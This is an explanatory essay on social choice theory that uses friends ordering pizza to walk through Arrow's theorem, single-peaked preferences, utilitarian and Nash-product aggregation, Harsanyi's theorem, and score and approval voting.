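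Step 3 covers the same pair as the starting point, anchovies against pepperoni, but its result is stronger. At the start Alice won only when both of the others opposed her, and now she wins whatever they think. After step 6 the group shares every strict preference Alice has, so she is a dictator.

### More people and more toppings

For a larger group, Starr and Moon use the same cycle but replace the three friends with sets of people. A set is decisive if the group ranks one pizza above another whenever everyone in the set does. By unanimity, the whole group is decisive. Starr and Moon divide any decisive set into two parts, then give everyone in one part Alice's ranking from Tuesday, everyone in the other part Bob's, and everyone outside the set Charlie's.

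Everyone in the decisive set prefers mushrooms to pepperoni, so the group does too. If the group also ranks anchovies above pepperoni, the people with Alice's ranking have prevailed alone, and by the six steps they are decisive. If it doesn't, pepperoni ranks at least as high as anchovies, and mushrooms rank above both. Then the people with Bob's ranking have prevailed alone on mushrooms against anchovies, so they are decisive. Either way, a smaller set is now decisive. Starting with 55 people and halving the set each time, we reach a single person in at most six rounds. This step assumes that the group is finite. Adding more toppings doesn't change the result, because the same kind of steps extend a person's power from any pair of toppings to any other.

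Geanakoplos (2005), in *Three brief proofs of Arrow's Impossibility Theorem*, finds the dictator more directly, and Nielsen, in *Limits to collective decision making*, retells the argument for beginners. Everyone starts with anchovies at the top of their ranking and, one at a time, moves them to the bottom. By unanimity, the group ranks anchovies first at the start and last at the end. The group can't rank them in the middle at any step. If it ranked mushrooms above anchovies and anchovies above pepperoni, everyone could put pepperoni above mushrooms without moving anchovies from the top or bottom of their own list, and unanimity would then contradict the group's ranking. So anchovies drop from first to last when one particular person moves them, and that person turns out to be the dictator. In *Arrow and Gibbard-Satterthwaite* (2026), Nipkow gives computer-checked versions of two of Geanakoplos's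 proofs.

With three people it's even possible to go through all the candidate rules. D'Antoni (2024), in *From Condorcet's paradox to Arrow*, considers rankings without ties, for which there are 6²¹⁶ conceivable rules, a number with 169 digits. Independence and unanimity leave only eight that could always give a ranking. Each one amounts to deciding, for each friend, whether that friend wins when alone against the other two:

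- If nobody does, the rule is majority voting.
- If everybody does, the minority always wins.
- If exactly one friend does, that friend is a dictator. There are three such rules.
- If exactly two do, the third friend always loses except when everyone agrees. There are three of these as well.

Tuesday's rankings produce a cycle under majority voting and the reverse cycle under minority rule. Suppose instead that the group does the opposite of what Alice wants unless all three agree. Let Alice keep her Tuesday ranking, while Bob ranks mushrooms, anchovies, pepperoni and Charlie ranks anchovies, pepperoni, mushrooms. The group overrules Alice by putting mushrooms above anchovies and pepperoni above mushrooms. But everyone prefers anchovies to pepperoni, so the group must also put anchovies above pepperoni, which completes a cycle. This leaves only the three dictatorships as possible rules.

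D'Antoni's general proof gives such a profile for every non-dictatorial rule in a group of any size. This makes precise the common remark that Arrow generalised Condorcet's paradox. Livson and Prokopenko (2025), in *Arrow's Impossibility Theorem as a Generalisation of Condorcet's Paradox*, extend the proof to people who are indifferent between some alternatives. They also show that with a longer menu, some profile produces a cycle through every alternative, so the group's preferences don't give even part of a ranking.

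### Which condition could the friends give up?

Arrow bans dictators, but his definition of one covers more than tyranny. The encyclopedia entry gives the example of Zelig, who has no tastes of his own and takes on those of whoever is nearest. If Charlie were like this, two of the three ballots would always match, so majority voting would always agree with him. He would be a "dictator" even though the rule is democratic. This can happen only because his preferences never vary independently of everyone else's. Once every profile is possible, a dictator also prevails when everyone else disagrees with him, which is much harder to accept.

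Few people would give up unanimity over pizza, though it runs into trouble when each person has a right to decide certain things alone.

Buchanan objected in 1954 to the demand for a group ranking, because he thought Arrow was expecting a group to be consistent in the way we expect one person to be. Arrow later answered that without a transitive ranking, the choice depends on the path taken to it, as it did when Charlie arranged the votes. The economist Charles Plott showed in 1973 that avoiding this path dependence requires less than Arrow demanded, since the group's strict preferences must be transitive but its ties needn't be.

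This escape is a poor one. Allan Gibbard proved that every rule it allows has a set of oligarchs. They get their way when they all agree, and each of them can stop the group from ranking a pizza above one that he or she prefers. If all three friends are oligarchs, the group ranks one pizza above another only when everybody does. On Tuesday the friends don't all agree on how to rank any two pizzas, so all three pizzas tie. With fewer oligarchs, ties are rarer but somebody loses their say, and if there is only one oligarch, that person is a dictator.

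### Pizzas from mild to hot

A more useful response is to ask whether the rule needs to handle every profile, since the group sometimes knows something about its members' tastes in advance.

Suppose the choice is between a mild, a medium and a hot pizza. Alice likes mild best, then medium, then hot. Charlie ranks them in the reverse order. Bob likes medium best and prefers hot to mild. Each has one favourite level of heat and likes pizzas less as they get milder or hotter than that. Preferences that follow this pattern along a shared scale are called single-peaked.

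Medium beats mild with the votes of Bob and Charlie, and beats hot with the votes of Alice and Bob. Hot beats mild with the votes of Bob and Charlie, so the group ranks medium first, hot second and mild third. Duncan Black proved in 1948 that majority voting between pairs always produces a ranking when an odd number of people have single-peaked preferences, and that the winner is the favourite of the median person.

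Bob is the median person when everyone is lined up by how hot they like their pizza, and his favourite wins. If someone proposes a hotter pizza, Bob and everyone whose favourite is milder than his vote against it, because it is further from what they like. Together they are more than half the group. A milder pizza would lose for the same reason.

Tuesday's profile doesn't fit any such line. A person with single-peaked preferences never ranks the middle of three pizzas last, but on Tuesday every pizza is somebody's last choice. Sen's condition, the subject of *A simple proof of Sen's possibility theorem on majority decisions*, is broader than Black's. There can be no cycle if every set of three alternatives includes one that nobody ranks first, one that nobody ranks second, or one that nobody ranks last. On Tuesday each pizza appears once in every place, so Sen's condition doesn't hold either.

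Black's result can fail for an even number of people. Suppose Charlie stays at home, while Alice still ranks mild, medium, hot and Bob still ranks medium, hot, mild. Mild then ties with medium and with hot, but both friends prefer medium to hot, so the ties don't fit into a ranking. Moulin fixes this by adding a "phantom" voter with a fixed single-peaked ranking, which makes the number of voters odd again. The phantom breaks ties but can't outvote Alice and Bob when they agree.

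Pizzas can be lined up by heat, size or price, but anchovies, mushrooms and pepperoni have no natural order. Talking first may help if the friends are really arguing about how salty the pizza should be. The encyclopedia entry cites evidence that discussion sometimes brings a group's preferences closer to fitting on a single line. But the friends can't count on this in advance, so Black's result solves the problem only for some menus and some groups.

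### Should the pepperoni matter?

Most voting theorists who want to keep ranked ballots give up independence. *Axiomatizations of a simple Condorcet voting method* (2025) concludes that the condition is probably too strong, and adds that no ranked method in practical use satisfies it.

There are good reasons to want independence, though. Mapping Ignorance's *Voting theory* (2021) defends it as a protection against manipulation by whoever controls the menu. If the group's choice between ham and pineapple can depend on whether pepperoni is available, someone who prefers ham might get it by claiming that the pepperoni has run out.

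Independence also stops similar alternatives from splitting their support. Maskin illustrates this with the 2016 Republican primaries. Suppose 40 percent of voters rank Trump first, Kasich second and Rubio third, 35 percent rank Kasich, Trump, Rubio, and 25 percent rank Rubio, Kasich, Trump. If only first choices count, Trump wins, although 60 percent of voters prefer Kasich to him. If Rubio's supporters ranked Kasich first instead, Kasich would win easily, even though nobody had changed their mind about Kasich and Trump. A rule that satisfies independence must rank Kasich and Trump the same way in both cases. Some theorists add that rules without independence give people more reason to misreport their preferences.

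Arrow also defended independence by arguing that a group can observe people's preferences only among alternatives it could actually choose. But this doesn't justify ignoring preferences about pepperoni while it is still on the menu. The political scientist Gerry Mackie accuses supporters of the condition of using "irrelevant" in two senses. In the 2000 US presidential election, how voters ranked Abraham Lincoln was irrelevant to the choice between Bush and Gore because Lincoln wasn't running. Independence also excludes how voters ranked Ralph Nader, even though he was on the ballot.

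Maskin argues against the condition on the grounds that rankings hold some evidence of how strongly people feel. Someone who knows only how Alice ranks three pizzas should expect a bigger gap in her liking between her first and third choices than between two neighbours on her list. Maskin's weaker condition therefore requires the group's order of two alternatives to stay the same only if everyone keeps both their own order of the two and the number of other alternatives they place in between. When everyone moves pepperoni to the bottom, that number changes on 11 of the Math Club's ballots, so the weaker condition allows the Borda count to switch from pineapple to ham.

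Maskin argues that this weaker condition still prevents spoilers, which he defines as alternatives that change the result by moving from the bottom of people's rankings to the top. Pepperoni isn't a spoiler by that definition, because it changed the result while ranked in the middle. It is a spoiler under Holliday and Pacuit's condition, because ham beats pepperoni 36 to 19 and would win the Borda count without it, but loses to pineapple when pepperoni is on the menu. So whether the weaker condition gives enough protection depends on which kind of spoiler one wants to prevent.

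Fairness can also require looking beyond the two alternatives being compared. The economist Marc Fleurbaey imagines Ann with ten apples and two oranges and Bob with three apples and eleven oranges. To find out whether either envies the other, we have to ask whether either would rather swap baskets. But the swap is a third alternative, so a rule that satisfies independence can't use the answer when it compares the original division with another one.

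The economist Ian Little raised a more basic objection in 1952. Independence links what the group would choose under different sets of tastes. Little saw no reason why, after the friends' tastes change, the new group ranking should resemble the old one in any particular respect. This is persuasive for a group that judges each evening on its own merits. It is less persuasive for friends who want to choose one rule and use it every day, since they will notice if the group's choice between ham and pineapple flips when nobody has changed which of the two they prefer.

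On balance, the case against the full condition is stronger, because it excludes a lot of information that most people would consider relevant. But without it, whoever controls the menu could change the result by adding or removing pizzas. If the friends use the Borda count, they should settle which pizzas are available before anyone fills in a ballot.

### What Arrow did not prove

Arrow proved that five particular conditions for a voting method conflict. The University of Michigan's article on the pizza vote goes further, concluding from his theorem that no voting method can consistently satisfy everyone's conception of a fair election, but Arrow didn't consider everyone's conception of fairness. Math Fun Facts' *Arrow's Impossibility Theorem* rejects the popular claim that there are no good or fair methods, pointing out that the theorem covers only methods in which people rank all the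 alternatives. It doesn't cover ballots that let people score each pizza.

Some voting methods have no secret dictator. The Borda count, for example, violates independence instead. Landsburg presents the dictator as the conclusion because that makes the argument easier to teach, but the theorem gives no reason to drop one condition rather than another.

The theorem also allows some rules to be much better than others, because it guarantees only that each rule runs into trouble in at least one profile. Of the three friends' 216 possible profiles without ties, only 12 produce a majority cycle. The Math Club's ballots don't produce one. In a 2012 interview that the San Diego Free Press (2017) quotes, Arrow stressed that violations are possible but not certain. He suggested applying different methods to real elections to see which breaks the conditions least.

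The political scientist William Riker concluded in 1982 that government by the will of the people is an incoherent idea. This would follow if a group could decide meaningfully only by having a method that gives a consistent ranking for every possible set of preferences. But friends who all prefer mushrooms to anchovies have a clear common preference, even if other sets of preferences would produce a cycle. On the Tuesday when their own preferences form a cycle, they have no common preference, and their rankings give them no reason to favour one pizza over another. They can still ask who would mind most, or draw lots.

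## Counting how strongly people feel

The friends can't tell from their rankings alone who would mind most. In 2007, contributors to the election-methods mailing list, an online forum about voting systems, argued over a pizza example that depends on how strongly people feel. A group of three to eight people must buy exactly one flavour of pizza. One person strongly objects to pepperoni, because of taste, an allergy or religion, and everyone else slightly prefers pepperoni to a vegetarian pizza.

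A contributor named Lomax used the example to attack the majority criterion, which requires an option to win if more than half the voters rank it first. Lomax favoured score voting, also called range voting, in which everyone gives each option a number within a fixed range and the highest total wins. Suppose the objector gives pepperoni 0 and the vegetarian pizza 99, while each of the others gives them 70 and 60. The vegetarian pizza wins 219 to 140 in a group of three, and 519 to 490 in a group of eight. In a group of eleven it loses 699 to 700, because the other ten people's 10-point preferences for pepperoni add up to 100, one more than the objector's 99-point preference for the vegetarian pizza.

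Another contributor doubted that the example reveals much about voting rules. If everyone agrees that the vegetarian pizza is the right choice, they can vote for it once they know about the objection, and even plurality rule will then pick it. The right choice also depends on details the example leaves out, such as whether the group has eaten vegetarian pizza every Wednesday for six months, in which case it may be time for pepperoni. And it isn't clear why the majority should use only 10 points of the range, since they can't tell whether their preferences are weak compared with someone else's. The last objection is the most serious because it applies to many other ways of counting strength of feeling.

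### Adding, multiplying and looking at the worst-off

Suppose Alice, Bob and Charlie score four pizzas, with 0 meaning no better than going without pizza:

| | Pepperoni | Four-cheese | Mushroom | Plain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 10 | 9 | 8 | 5 |
| Bob | 10 | 9 | 8 | 5 |
| Charlie | 0 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Sum | 20 | 21 | 20 | 15 |
| Product | 0 | 243 | 256 | 125 |
| Lowest score | 0 | 3 | 4 | 5 |

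Majority rule picks pepperoni, which beats every other pizza by two votes to one. The Borda count picks it too, with 6 points to four-cheese's 5. Three rules that use the scores each pick something else.

The utilitarian rule adds up everyone's scores and picks the option with the highest total, which here is four-cheese. Switching from pepperoni to four-cheese lowers Alice's and Bob's scores by one point each but raises Charlie's by three, so the total rises. Switching from four-cheese to mushroom lowers Alice's and Bob's scores by another point each and raises Charlie's by only one, so the total falls.

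Multiplying the scores favours mushroom. The product is called the Nash product, after the mathematician John Nash, and it changes in proportion to each score. Moving from four-cheese to mushroom lowers Alice's and Bob's scores by a ninth each but raises Charlie's by a third, so the product increases. If anyone gives a pizza 0, its product is 0, however much the others love it.

Maximin picks the plain pizza because its lowest score is higher than that of any other pizza. Compared with mushroom, plain gives Charlie one more point but Alice and Bob three fewer points each.

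People may disagree about which of these choices is fairest, and experimenters have studied this question. But before the friends can argue about fairness, they need to know whether Charlie's 5 means the same as Alice's.

### What is a point worth?

In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed how to derive numbers like these from a person's choices between lotteries. Charlie's 4 for mushroom, for example, would mean that he is indifferent between getting mushroom for certain and an 80 percent chance of plain with a 20 percent chance of pepperoni, which also gives him an average score of 4. A person whose choices follow this pattern maximises expected utility, the average of the possible utilities weighted by their probabilities.

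This method compares Charlie's preferences with one another, but it doesn't fix the size of a point. If we double his scores to 0, 6, 8 and 10, they describe exactly the same choices, since 8 is still 80 percent of the way from his worst pizza to his best. The group's results nevertheless change:

| | Pepperoni | Four-cheese | Mushroom | Plain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice and Bob, each | 10 | 9 | 8 | 5 |
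| Charlie, doubled | 0 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
| Sum | 20 | 24 | 24 | 20 |
| Product | 0 | 486 | 512 | 250 |
| Lowest score | 0 | 6 | 8 | 5 |

Four-cheese now ties with mushroom on the sum, and the maximin choice changes from plain to mushroom. Only the Nash product still gives the same winner, because doubling Charlie's scores doubles every product.

The sum and maximin respond to the change in opposite ways. Charlie's larger numbers give him more influence on the sum, so it moves towards what he likes. But they also make him look better off, so maximin depends less on his scores and more on those of Alice and Bob, who get only 5 from plain.

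Any pizza on the menu can get the highest total if Charlie's scores are multiplied by a suitable number. Pepperoni wins if the multiplier is below two-thirds, four-cheese if it is between two-thirds and 2, mushroom if it is between 2 and 6, and plain if it is above 6. Jobst described the general problem in an essay posted to the same mailing list. If *u*₁ and *u*₂ are two people's utilities, then *u*₁ + *u*₂, 2*u*₁ + *u*₂ and *u*₁ + 2*u*₂ are all equally valid as their sum.

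Many economists conclude that we can't compare utilities between people. Ng argues in *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* that we can, using the 19th-century economist Francis Edgeworth's idea of the smallest increase in happiness that a person can perceive. If everyone used that increase as the unit, the friends could ask how many units Alice would lose by giving up pepperoni and how many Charlie would gain. This gives a point a definite meaning, but the friends would still need a way to count the units and a reason to think that one unit matters equally for everybody.

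A more mechanical solution is to stretch everyone's scores to the same range. Peitler and Schlag (2023), in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, give each person's worst alternative 0 and best alternative 1, then add up the scores. Doubling Charlie's original scores no longer changes the result. On this scale, Alice and Bob give the four pizzas 1, 0.8, 0.6 and 0, and Charlie gives them 0, 0.6, 0.8 and 1. Four-cheese wins with 2.2, ahead of pepperoni and mushroom with 2 each.

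The drawback is that the result depends on the menu. If the pizzeria runs out of plain, mushroom becomes the worst pizza for Alice and Bob and drops to 0 on their scales. Four-cheese drops from 0.8 to 0.5 for each of them, and pepperoni now beats it by 2 to 1.75. Peitler and Schlag also describe a version that sets the range using every possible alternative, including those not on the menu. Running out of plain then doesn't change the result, but somebody has to decide which alternatives count as possible.

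They defend this second version with an example from the economist David Pearce. Four of the five children in a kindergarten group prefer *x* to *y* because they would each get 1,001 toys under *x* and 1,000 under *y*. The fifth prefers *y* because it would cure an illness that would kill the child under *x*. To see how small the four children's gain is, we have to compare it with something else that could happen to them, such as dying. Arrow's independence condition forbids this comparison if the group is choosing only between *x* and *y*.

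Both versions assume that the gap between their best and worst options matters equally to everyone. This is a reasonable way to give people equal influence, but a less convincing way to measure how strongly they feel, because someone who hardly cares which pizza arrives gets the same range as someone who cares a great deal.

### Harsanyi's argument for adding

Even if the friends agree on a scale, they need a reason to add their utilities instead of combining them in some other way. The most influential one comes from the economist John Harsanyi. Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, derived a weighted sum from three assumptions, which Mongin and Pivato (2018), in *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty*, state as follows:

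- Each person's preferences between lotteries satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, so each person maximises expected utility.
- The group's preferences between lotteries satisfy the same axioms.
- If everyone is indifferent between two lotteries, so is the group. If somebody prefers one of them and nobody prefers the other, the group prefers it too.

Harsanyi's aggregation theorem is that the group's utility *W* for any lottery *p* must then have the form

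*W*(*p*) = *a*₁*U*₁(*p*) + *a*₂*U*₂(*p*) + … + *a*ₙ*U*ₙ(*p*) + *b*,

where each *U* is one person's utility, each *a* is a positive weight and *b* is a constant.

The pizza example shows where the sum comes from. Suppose the friends toss a coin between pepperoni and plain. Alice and Bob each have an expected utility of 7.5, and Charlie has 2.5. Because the group maximises expected utility, it must value the toss halfway between the two pizzas. Now imagine a fifth pizza that gives the friends those same utilities for certain. Each friend is indifferent between it and the toss, so the group must be too. The group's value for a pizza therefore depends only on the three friends' utilities, and if those utilities are halfway between those of two other pizzas, its value must also be halfway between theirs. The same is true for any other mixture. Only a weighted sum plus a constant always has this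 property.

The theorem doesn't specify how much weight each friend gets. Changing the weight on Charlie has the same effect as multiplying his scores, so all four pizzas remain possible. In 1955 Harsanyi accepted that different observers would weight people differently. He later proposed choosing scales that make the weights equal, but Mongin and Pivato object that nothing in the theorem justifies this step.

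Harsanyi had a second argument that does lead to equal weights. He asked us to imagine judging the pizzas without knowing which of the three friends we are, with a one-in-three chance of being each. With the original scores, four-cheese averages 7 and pepperoni about 6.7. The philosopher John Rawls imagined people choosing principles for a whole society from a similar position of ignorance, but he argued that they should choose what is best for whoever is worst off, which here would mean ordering plain.

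The argument also requires someone to imagine eating mushroom pizza with Charlie's tastes and then with Alice's, and to compare the two, which is an unusual thing to do. Giving everyone equal weight means little while the size of a point is arbitrary, because halving a person's weight and doubling their utilities leaves the formula unchanged.

### Do lottery choices measure well-being?

Sen questioned whether the theorem has anything to do with utilitarianism. Utilitarians want to add up well-being, whereas von Neumann and Morgenstern's numbers describe choices between lotteries. Charlie might choose plain for certain over a gamble on something better because he likes plain almost as much, or because he dislikes taking risks.

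The difference could change which pizza the friends order. Suppose each person's well-being is the square of their number in the first table. Each friend's ranking of the pizzas and the lotteries stays the same, but the totals become 200 for pepperoni, 171 for four-cheese, 144 for mushroom and 75 for plain. Someone who adds up well-being would therefore order pepperoni instead of four-cheese, which has the highest total in the original numbers.

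Greaves writes in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism* that most of the literature sides with Sen and the economist John Weymark, who developed the objection, but she defends Harsanyi. She thinks the disagreement is mostly about what "well-being" means. She argues that before decision theory, words like this didn't refer to one precise quantity, so there was no established scale for Harsanyi to confuse with his own. He proposed a precise meaning and then showed that, under that meaning, the group's good is a sum.

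Her argument answers the charge that Harsanyi made a mistake. But if the scale is partly a matter of choice, the friends still need a reason to choose the one based on lotteries, especially when another scale would give them a different pizza. Mongin and Pivato take a middle position, pointing out that critics have shown only that the numbers might not measure well-being, and that additional assumptions could justify using them that way. Harsanyi's case for adding still has firm supporters. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025) call it compelling in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*.

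### When friends disagree about the odds

Harsanyi's theorem also assumes that everybody assigns the same probabilities. Suppose the pizzeria offers a surprise pizza that will be either pepperoni or mushroom. Alice and Bob are 90 percent sure it will be pepperoni, so they each expect 9.8 points from it and prefer it to four-cheese, which gives them 9 each. Charlie is 90 percent sure it will be mushroom, so he expects 3.6 points from it and also prefers it to four-cheese, which gives him 3.

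The friends all want the surprise. But pepperoni and mushroom each have a total utility of 20, so a group that adds its members' utilities expects 20 from the surprise, whatever probability it uses, and 21 from four-cheese. The group must either overrule a unanimous preference or give up maximising expected total utility.

Mongin proved in 1995 that this problem is general. If two people have different tastes and different beliefs, and agree on at least one comparison, no group preference can both maximise expected utility and respect all their shared preferences. In the pizza case, it is probably best to check the facts with the pizzeria or, failing that, to overrule the friends, because their agreement rests on a mistake, like that of the two duellists.

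### Diamond's coin toss

The economist Peter Diamond objected in 1967 to treating the group as if it were a single person facing a lottery. Suppose only Alice and Bob are eating, and they can order one of two pizzas. The first gives Alice a utility of 1 and Bob 0, and the second does the reverse. If the group cares about them equally, it is indifferent between the two pizzas. Under expected utility theory, it must then also be indifferent between ordering either pizza and tossing a coin to choose. Diamond thought the toss was better, because it gives both people a chance of getting the pizza they prefer.

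Jobst gives the same argument with two strangers, one of whom will receive a million dollars. Jobst first proves that some plausible conditions lead to adding utilities, then rejects one of them because it leaves no room for a fair lottery. Jobst mentions the Gini rule as an alternative. For three people, it multiplies the highest utility by 1, the middle one by 3 and the lowest by 5, then adds the results. If the friends apply it to their expected utilities, it favours Diamond's coin toss over either pizza. On their original scores, it picks mushroom, by 52 points to 51 for four-cheese.

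Defenders of Harsanyi can reply that after the coin toss, one person has a pizza they like and the other doesn't, just as if someone had picked the pizza outright. They can also treat losing a fair toss and losing through favouritism as different outcomes with different utilities, which lets the group value fairness and still maximise expected utility. The second reply takes Diamond's concern more seriously, but it requires the friends to score the method of choosing as well as the pizzas.

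### Nash's bargain

Nash's 1950 theory of bargaining avoids the need to compare people's points. It describes people who can reach an agreement or go their separate ways, and it measures each person's gain from what they would get without a deal. Nash worked with two people, but the result extends to three. His conditions on the agreement are:

- Efficiency. No other available agreement is better for somebody and worse for nobody.
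- Symmetry. If the possible gains are the same from everyone's point of view, everyone gains equally.
- Scale invariance. Multiplying one person's utilities by a positive number, or adding a constant to them, doesn't change the agreement.
- Independence. If some alternatives disappear but the chosen agreement is still available, the choice stays the same.

The last of these differs from Arrow's similarly named independence condition because it concerns only what happens when the set of possible agreements shrinks. Nash also assumed that people can agree on lotteries and that at least one agreement would make everybody better off. He proved that the only rule meeting all the conditions is to maximise the product of everyone's gains.

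The friends' scores show how the proof works. By scale invariance, we can divide Alice's and Bob's scores by 8 and Charlie's by 4, so that mushroom gives each of them 1:

| | Pepperoni | Four-cheese | Mushroom | Plain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 1.25 | 1.125 | 1 | 0.625 |
| Bob | 1.25 | 1.125 | 1 | 0.625 |
| Charlie | 0 | 0.75 | 1 | 1.25 |
| Sum | 2.5 | 3 | 3 | 2.5 |

No pizza gives the three friends gains that add up to more than 3, so no lottery between pizzas does either. A larger, imaginary menu could offer every combination of gains that adds up to 3 or less. That menu looks the same to all three friends, so symmetry and efficiency require a gain of 1 each. The larger menu contains everything on the real one, including mushroom, which gives exactly those gains. By independence, the friends choose mushroom from the real menu too.

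Nash's rule needs no common unit, but it does need a no-agreement point. So far that point has been going without pizza, scored as 0. If Alice and Bob each have leftovers at home worth 5 points to them, we subtract 5 from their scores before multiplying. Mushroom then gets 3 × 3 × 4 = 36 and four-cheese gets 4 × 4 × 3 = 48, so four-cheese now wins. If instead only Charlie has leftovers, worth 4 points to him, plain wins because it is the only pizza he prefers to going home.

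Adding up the scores would pick the same pizza in either case, since subtracting a constant from one person's scores lowers every pizza's total equally. Nash's result makes sense as a prediction of how people bargain, because a person who can easily walk away can hold out for more. It is harder to defend as a standard of fairness, because having lasagne in the fridge doesn't give Alice and Bob a better claim to four-cheese.

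The friends must also exclude any pizza that leaves somebody worse off than no agreement, because two losses multiply to a positive number. If Alice and Bob each had leftovers worth 9, plain would give them gains of −4 each and Charlie a gain of 5. The product would be 80, the highest of the four, even though Alice and Bob would both rather go home and eat their leftovers.

### Garrabrant's case for geometric averaging

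The mathematician Scott Garrabrant recommends Nash's rule as a general way to combine people's utilities, even when nobody is bargaining. He describes it as taking a geometric average. For three people, this is the cube root of the product of their utilities, so it ranks the pizzas in the same order as the product does. People with more say can have larger weights, which are used as exponents in the product.

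Garrabrant starts with someone who has to choose without knowing which person they are. A utilitarian maximises the average utility and an egalitarian maximises the lowest, so both need a common scale for comparing people's utilities. An unfortunate choice of scale lets one person dominate the decision. In Garrabrant's examples, the utilitarian gives nearly all the resources to Cookie Monster, because he gets so much utility from each cookie. The egalitarian makes everyone else sacrifice for the tiniest improvement in the life of Oscar the Grouch, who is miserable whatever happens.

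He then shows that if people can use lotteries and some choice makes everyone better off than their zero point, there is always a scale on which the utilitarian and the egalitarian can agree. The choice they agree on is the one with the highest geometric average. For the friends, doubling Charlie's scores gives that scale. Mushroom is then worth 8 to each of them, and no pizza has a higher sum or a higher minimum.

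This is an attractive compromise, but the fact that the utilitarian and the egalitarian agree on one scale doesn't show that the scale is correct. If Charlie's original numbers were comparable with the others', the utilitarian would still choose four-cheese and the egalitarian would still choose plain. Garrabrant's argument is strongest when there is no principled way to compare utilities, though he thinks fairness may favour the geometric average even when there is one.

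Geometric averaging also conflicts with Harsanyi's requirement that the group maximise expected utility. In Diamond's example, each pizza gives a product of 0, while the coin toss gives each person an expected utility of one half, for a product of a quarter. Garrabrant accepts the conflict and rejects the requirement, using the example of a married couple choosing where to live. The wife prefers Atlanta and the husband prefers Boston. His preference is stronger, so they would choose Boston if those were the only options. Then he learns that he has an 80 percent chance of a job in California, which he would love. They decide to move to Atlanta if the job falls through, because he already benefits so much from the plan as a whole.

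Suppose Atlanta is worth 2 to her and 1 to him, Boston 1 and 3, and California 1 and 9. Multiplying their values favors Boston over Atlanta, by 3 to 2. But if there is an 80 percent chance of California, the product favors Atlanta as the fallback. Falling back on Atlanta gives her an expected 1.2 and him 7.4, for a product of 8.88, while falling back on Boston gives them 1 and 7.8, for a product of 7.8.

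One standard objection is that people like this are easy to exploit. Somebody could let them plan on Atlanta, wait for the job to fall through and then charge them to switch to Boston. Garrabrant answers that they wouldn't pay and would stick to the plan, because it was fair to the wife when they made it and she had accepted the chance of California as part of it.

Critics have also suggested that the husband could promise to compensate his wife if they ended up in Boston. This might suit both of them better, but Garrabrant assumes such compensation isn't practical for a decision this large. Another suggestion is to count "Atlanta after missing out on the job" as a different outcome from "Atlanta", so that the couple can maximise expected utility. Critics also object that a couple has a procedure for making decisions, and we shouldn't expect it to behave like one person's preferences. Peitler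 and Schlag similarly note that Nash's solution can't come from a group preference that satisfies von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms.

These replies weaken the claim that geometric averaging is a new kind of rationality more than they weaken the case for using it as a fair way to choose a pizza. For a practical rule, the no-agreement point is a bigger problem, especially with three or more people. If Charlie walks out, Alice and Bob may still be able to buy pepperoni. Their no-agreement score would then be 10 each, and no deal with Charlie could improve on it. Before the friends can use the product, they have to agree on what happens if only some of them reach a deal.

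### Score and approval ballots

Score voting directly records how strongly people feel about each option. Five staff members at FairVote, an American group that campaigns for ranked-choice voting, tried several methods to choose their lunch. When they scored each option from 0 to 10, pizza won with 22 points, while Chinese and Middle Eastern food got 20 each. Only one person, Neal, preferred pizza to the other options, but two people who preferred Middle Eastern food gave pizza 7 and 5. In a sequential runoff, pizza was eliminated first, Neal's vote went to Chinese food, and Chinese food won three to two.

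Neal ranked Chinese food above Middle Eastern food but gave both a score of 0. If he had given Chinese food 3 points, it would have won on scores as well. A score ballot can record more information than a ranking, but people don't always provide it. Two people may also mean different things by a 7.

*The "Majority criterion" and Range Voting*, a page in favour of the method, gives a larger example. Fifty-one voters give X 99 points, Y 50 and Z 0, while 49 voters give Y 99, Z 10 and X 0. Y wins by 7,401 points to 5,049, although a majority prefers X. The page also points out that the majority could still make X win by giving it 99 and everything else 0. Shentrup and Smith (2015) observe that if everyone exaggerates this way, score voting between two alternatives becomes ordinary majority voting.

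The friends could also count the same ballots by comparing each pizza's middle score instead of its total. *A theory of measuring, electing, and ranking* (Balinski and Laraki, 2007) proposes a method of this kind, called majority judgement, in which voters grade the alternatives. One extreme grade has little effect on the middle one. But the pizzas' middle scores here are 10, 9, 8 and 5, so pepperoni wins with 10, and it would still win however much Charlie hated it.

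Approval ballots require less detail from voters. Each person marks every option they find acceptable, and the option with the most marks wins. *Is the Condorcet Winner the True Compromise?* argues for this method using an example of three friends choosing a restaurant. Two like Pizza Palace best but are happy with a vegan restaurant, Veg n' Go, and the third is a vegan who can't eat at Pizza Palace. Pizza Palace wins a majority vote two to one, but Veg n' Go wins an approval vote three to two.

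The two methods may also have disagreed in a real election, held by the Institute of Management Sciences in 1985, in which voters gave both kinds of information. The approval winner had 1,038 approvals to a rival's 908, but the rival appeared to lead 901 to 900 in a two-way comparison. Many voters must have found both candidates acceptable, which the comparison alone wouldn't have shown. Computer scientists have studied how much total satisfaction a group can lose when it has only such comparisons.

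An approval ballot hides all differences among the acceptable alternatives, and the result depends on where people draw the line. The friends' original scores are compatible with all of these honest ballots:

| Alice and Bob approve | Charlie approves | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| pepperoni | plain | pepperoni, with 2 approvals |
| pepperoni, four-cheese | four-cheese, mushroom, plain | four-cheese, with 3 |
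| pepperoni, four-cheese, mushroom | mushroom, plain | mushroom, with 3 |
| all four | plain | plain, with 3 |

Each person honestly approves every pizza above some point on their own list. But "acceptable" can mean anything from "my favourite" to "better than going hungry", so any of the four pizzas can win, depending on where people draw the line. The ballots are easier to interpret when everyone means the same thing by "acceptable", such as "there is something here I can eat".

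## Voting on toppings one at a time

Suppose the friends can have any combination of ham, pineapple and anchovies, and they hold a separate majority vote on each topping. Alice wants ham and pineapple, Bob wants ham and anchovies, and Charlie wants pineapple and anchovies.

| | Ham | Pineapple | Anchovies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | yes | yes | no |
| Bob | yes | no | yes |
| Charlie | no | yes | yes |
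| Result | yes, 2–1 | yes, 2–1 | yes, 2–1 |

They get a pizza with all three toppings, which nobody asked for.

This could still be a good compromise. Each friend gets everything they wanted plus one topping they didn't, which makes three mistakes in total. Ham and pineapple would be perfect for Alice, but Bob and Charlie would each have one unwanted topping and one missing, which makes four. Every other pizza has more than three mistakes, so if every mistake bothers the friends equally, they have chosen well.

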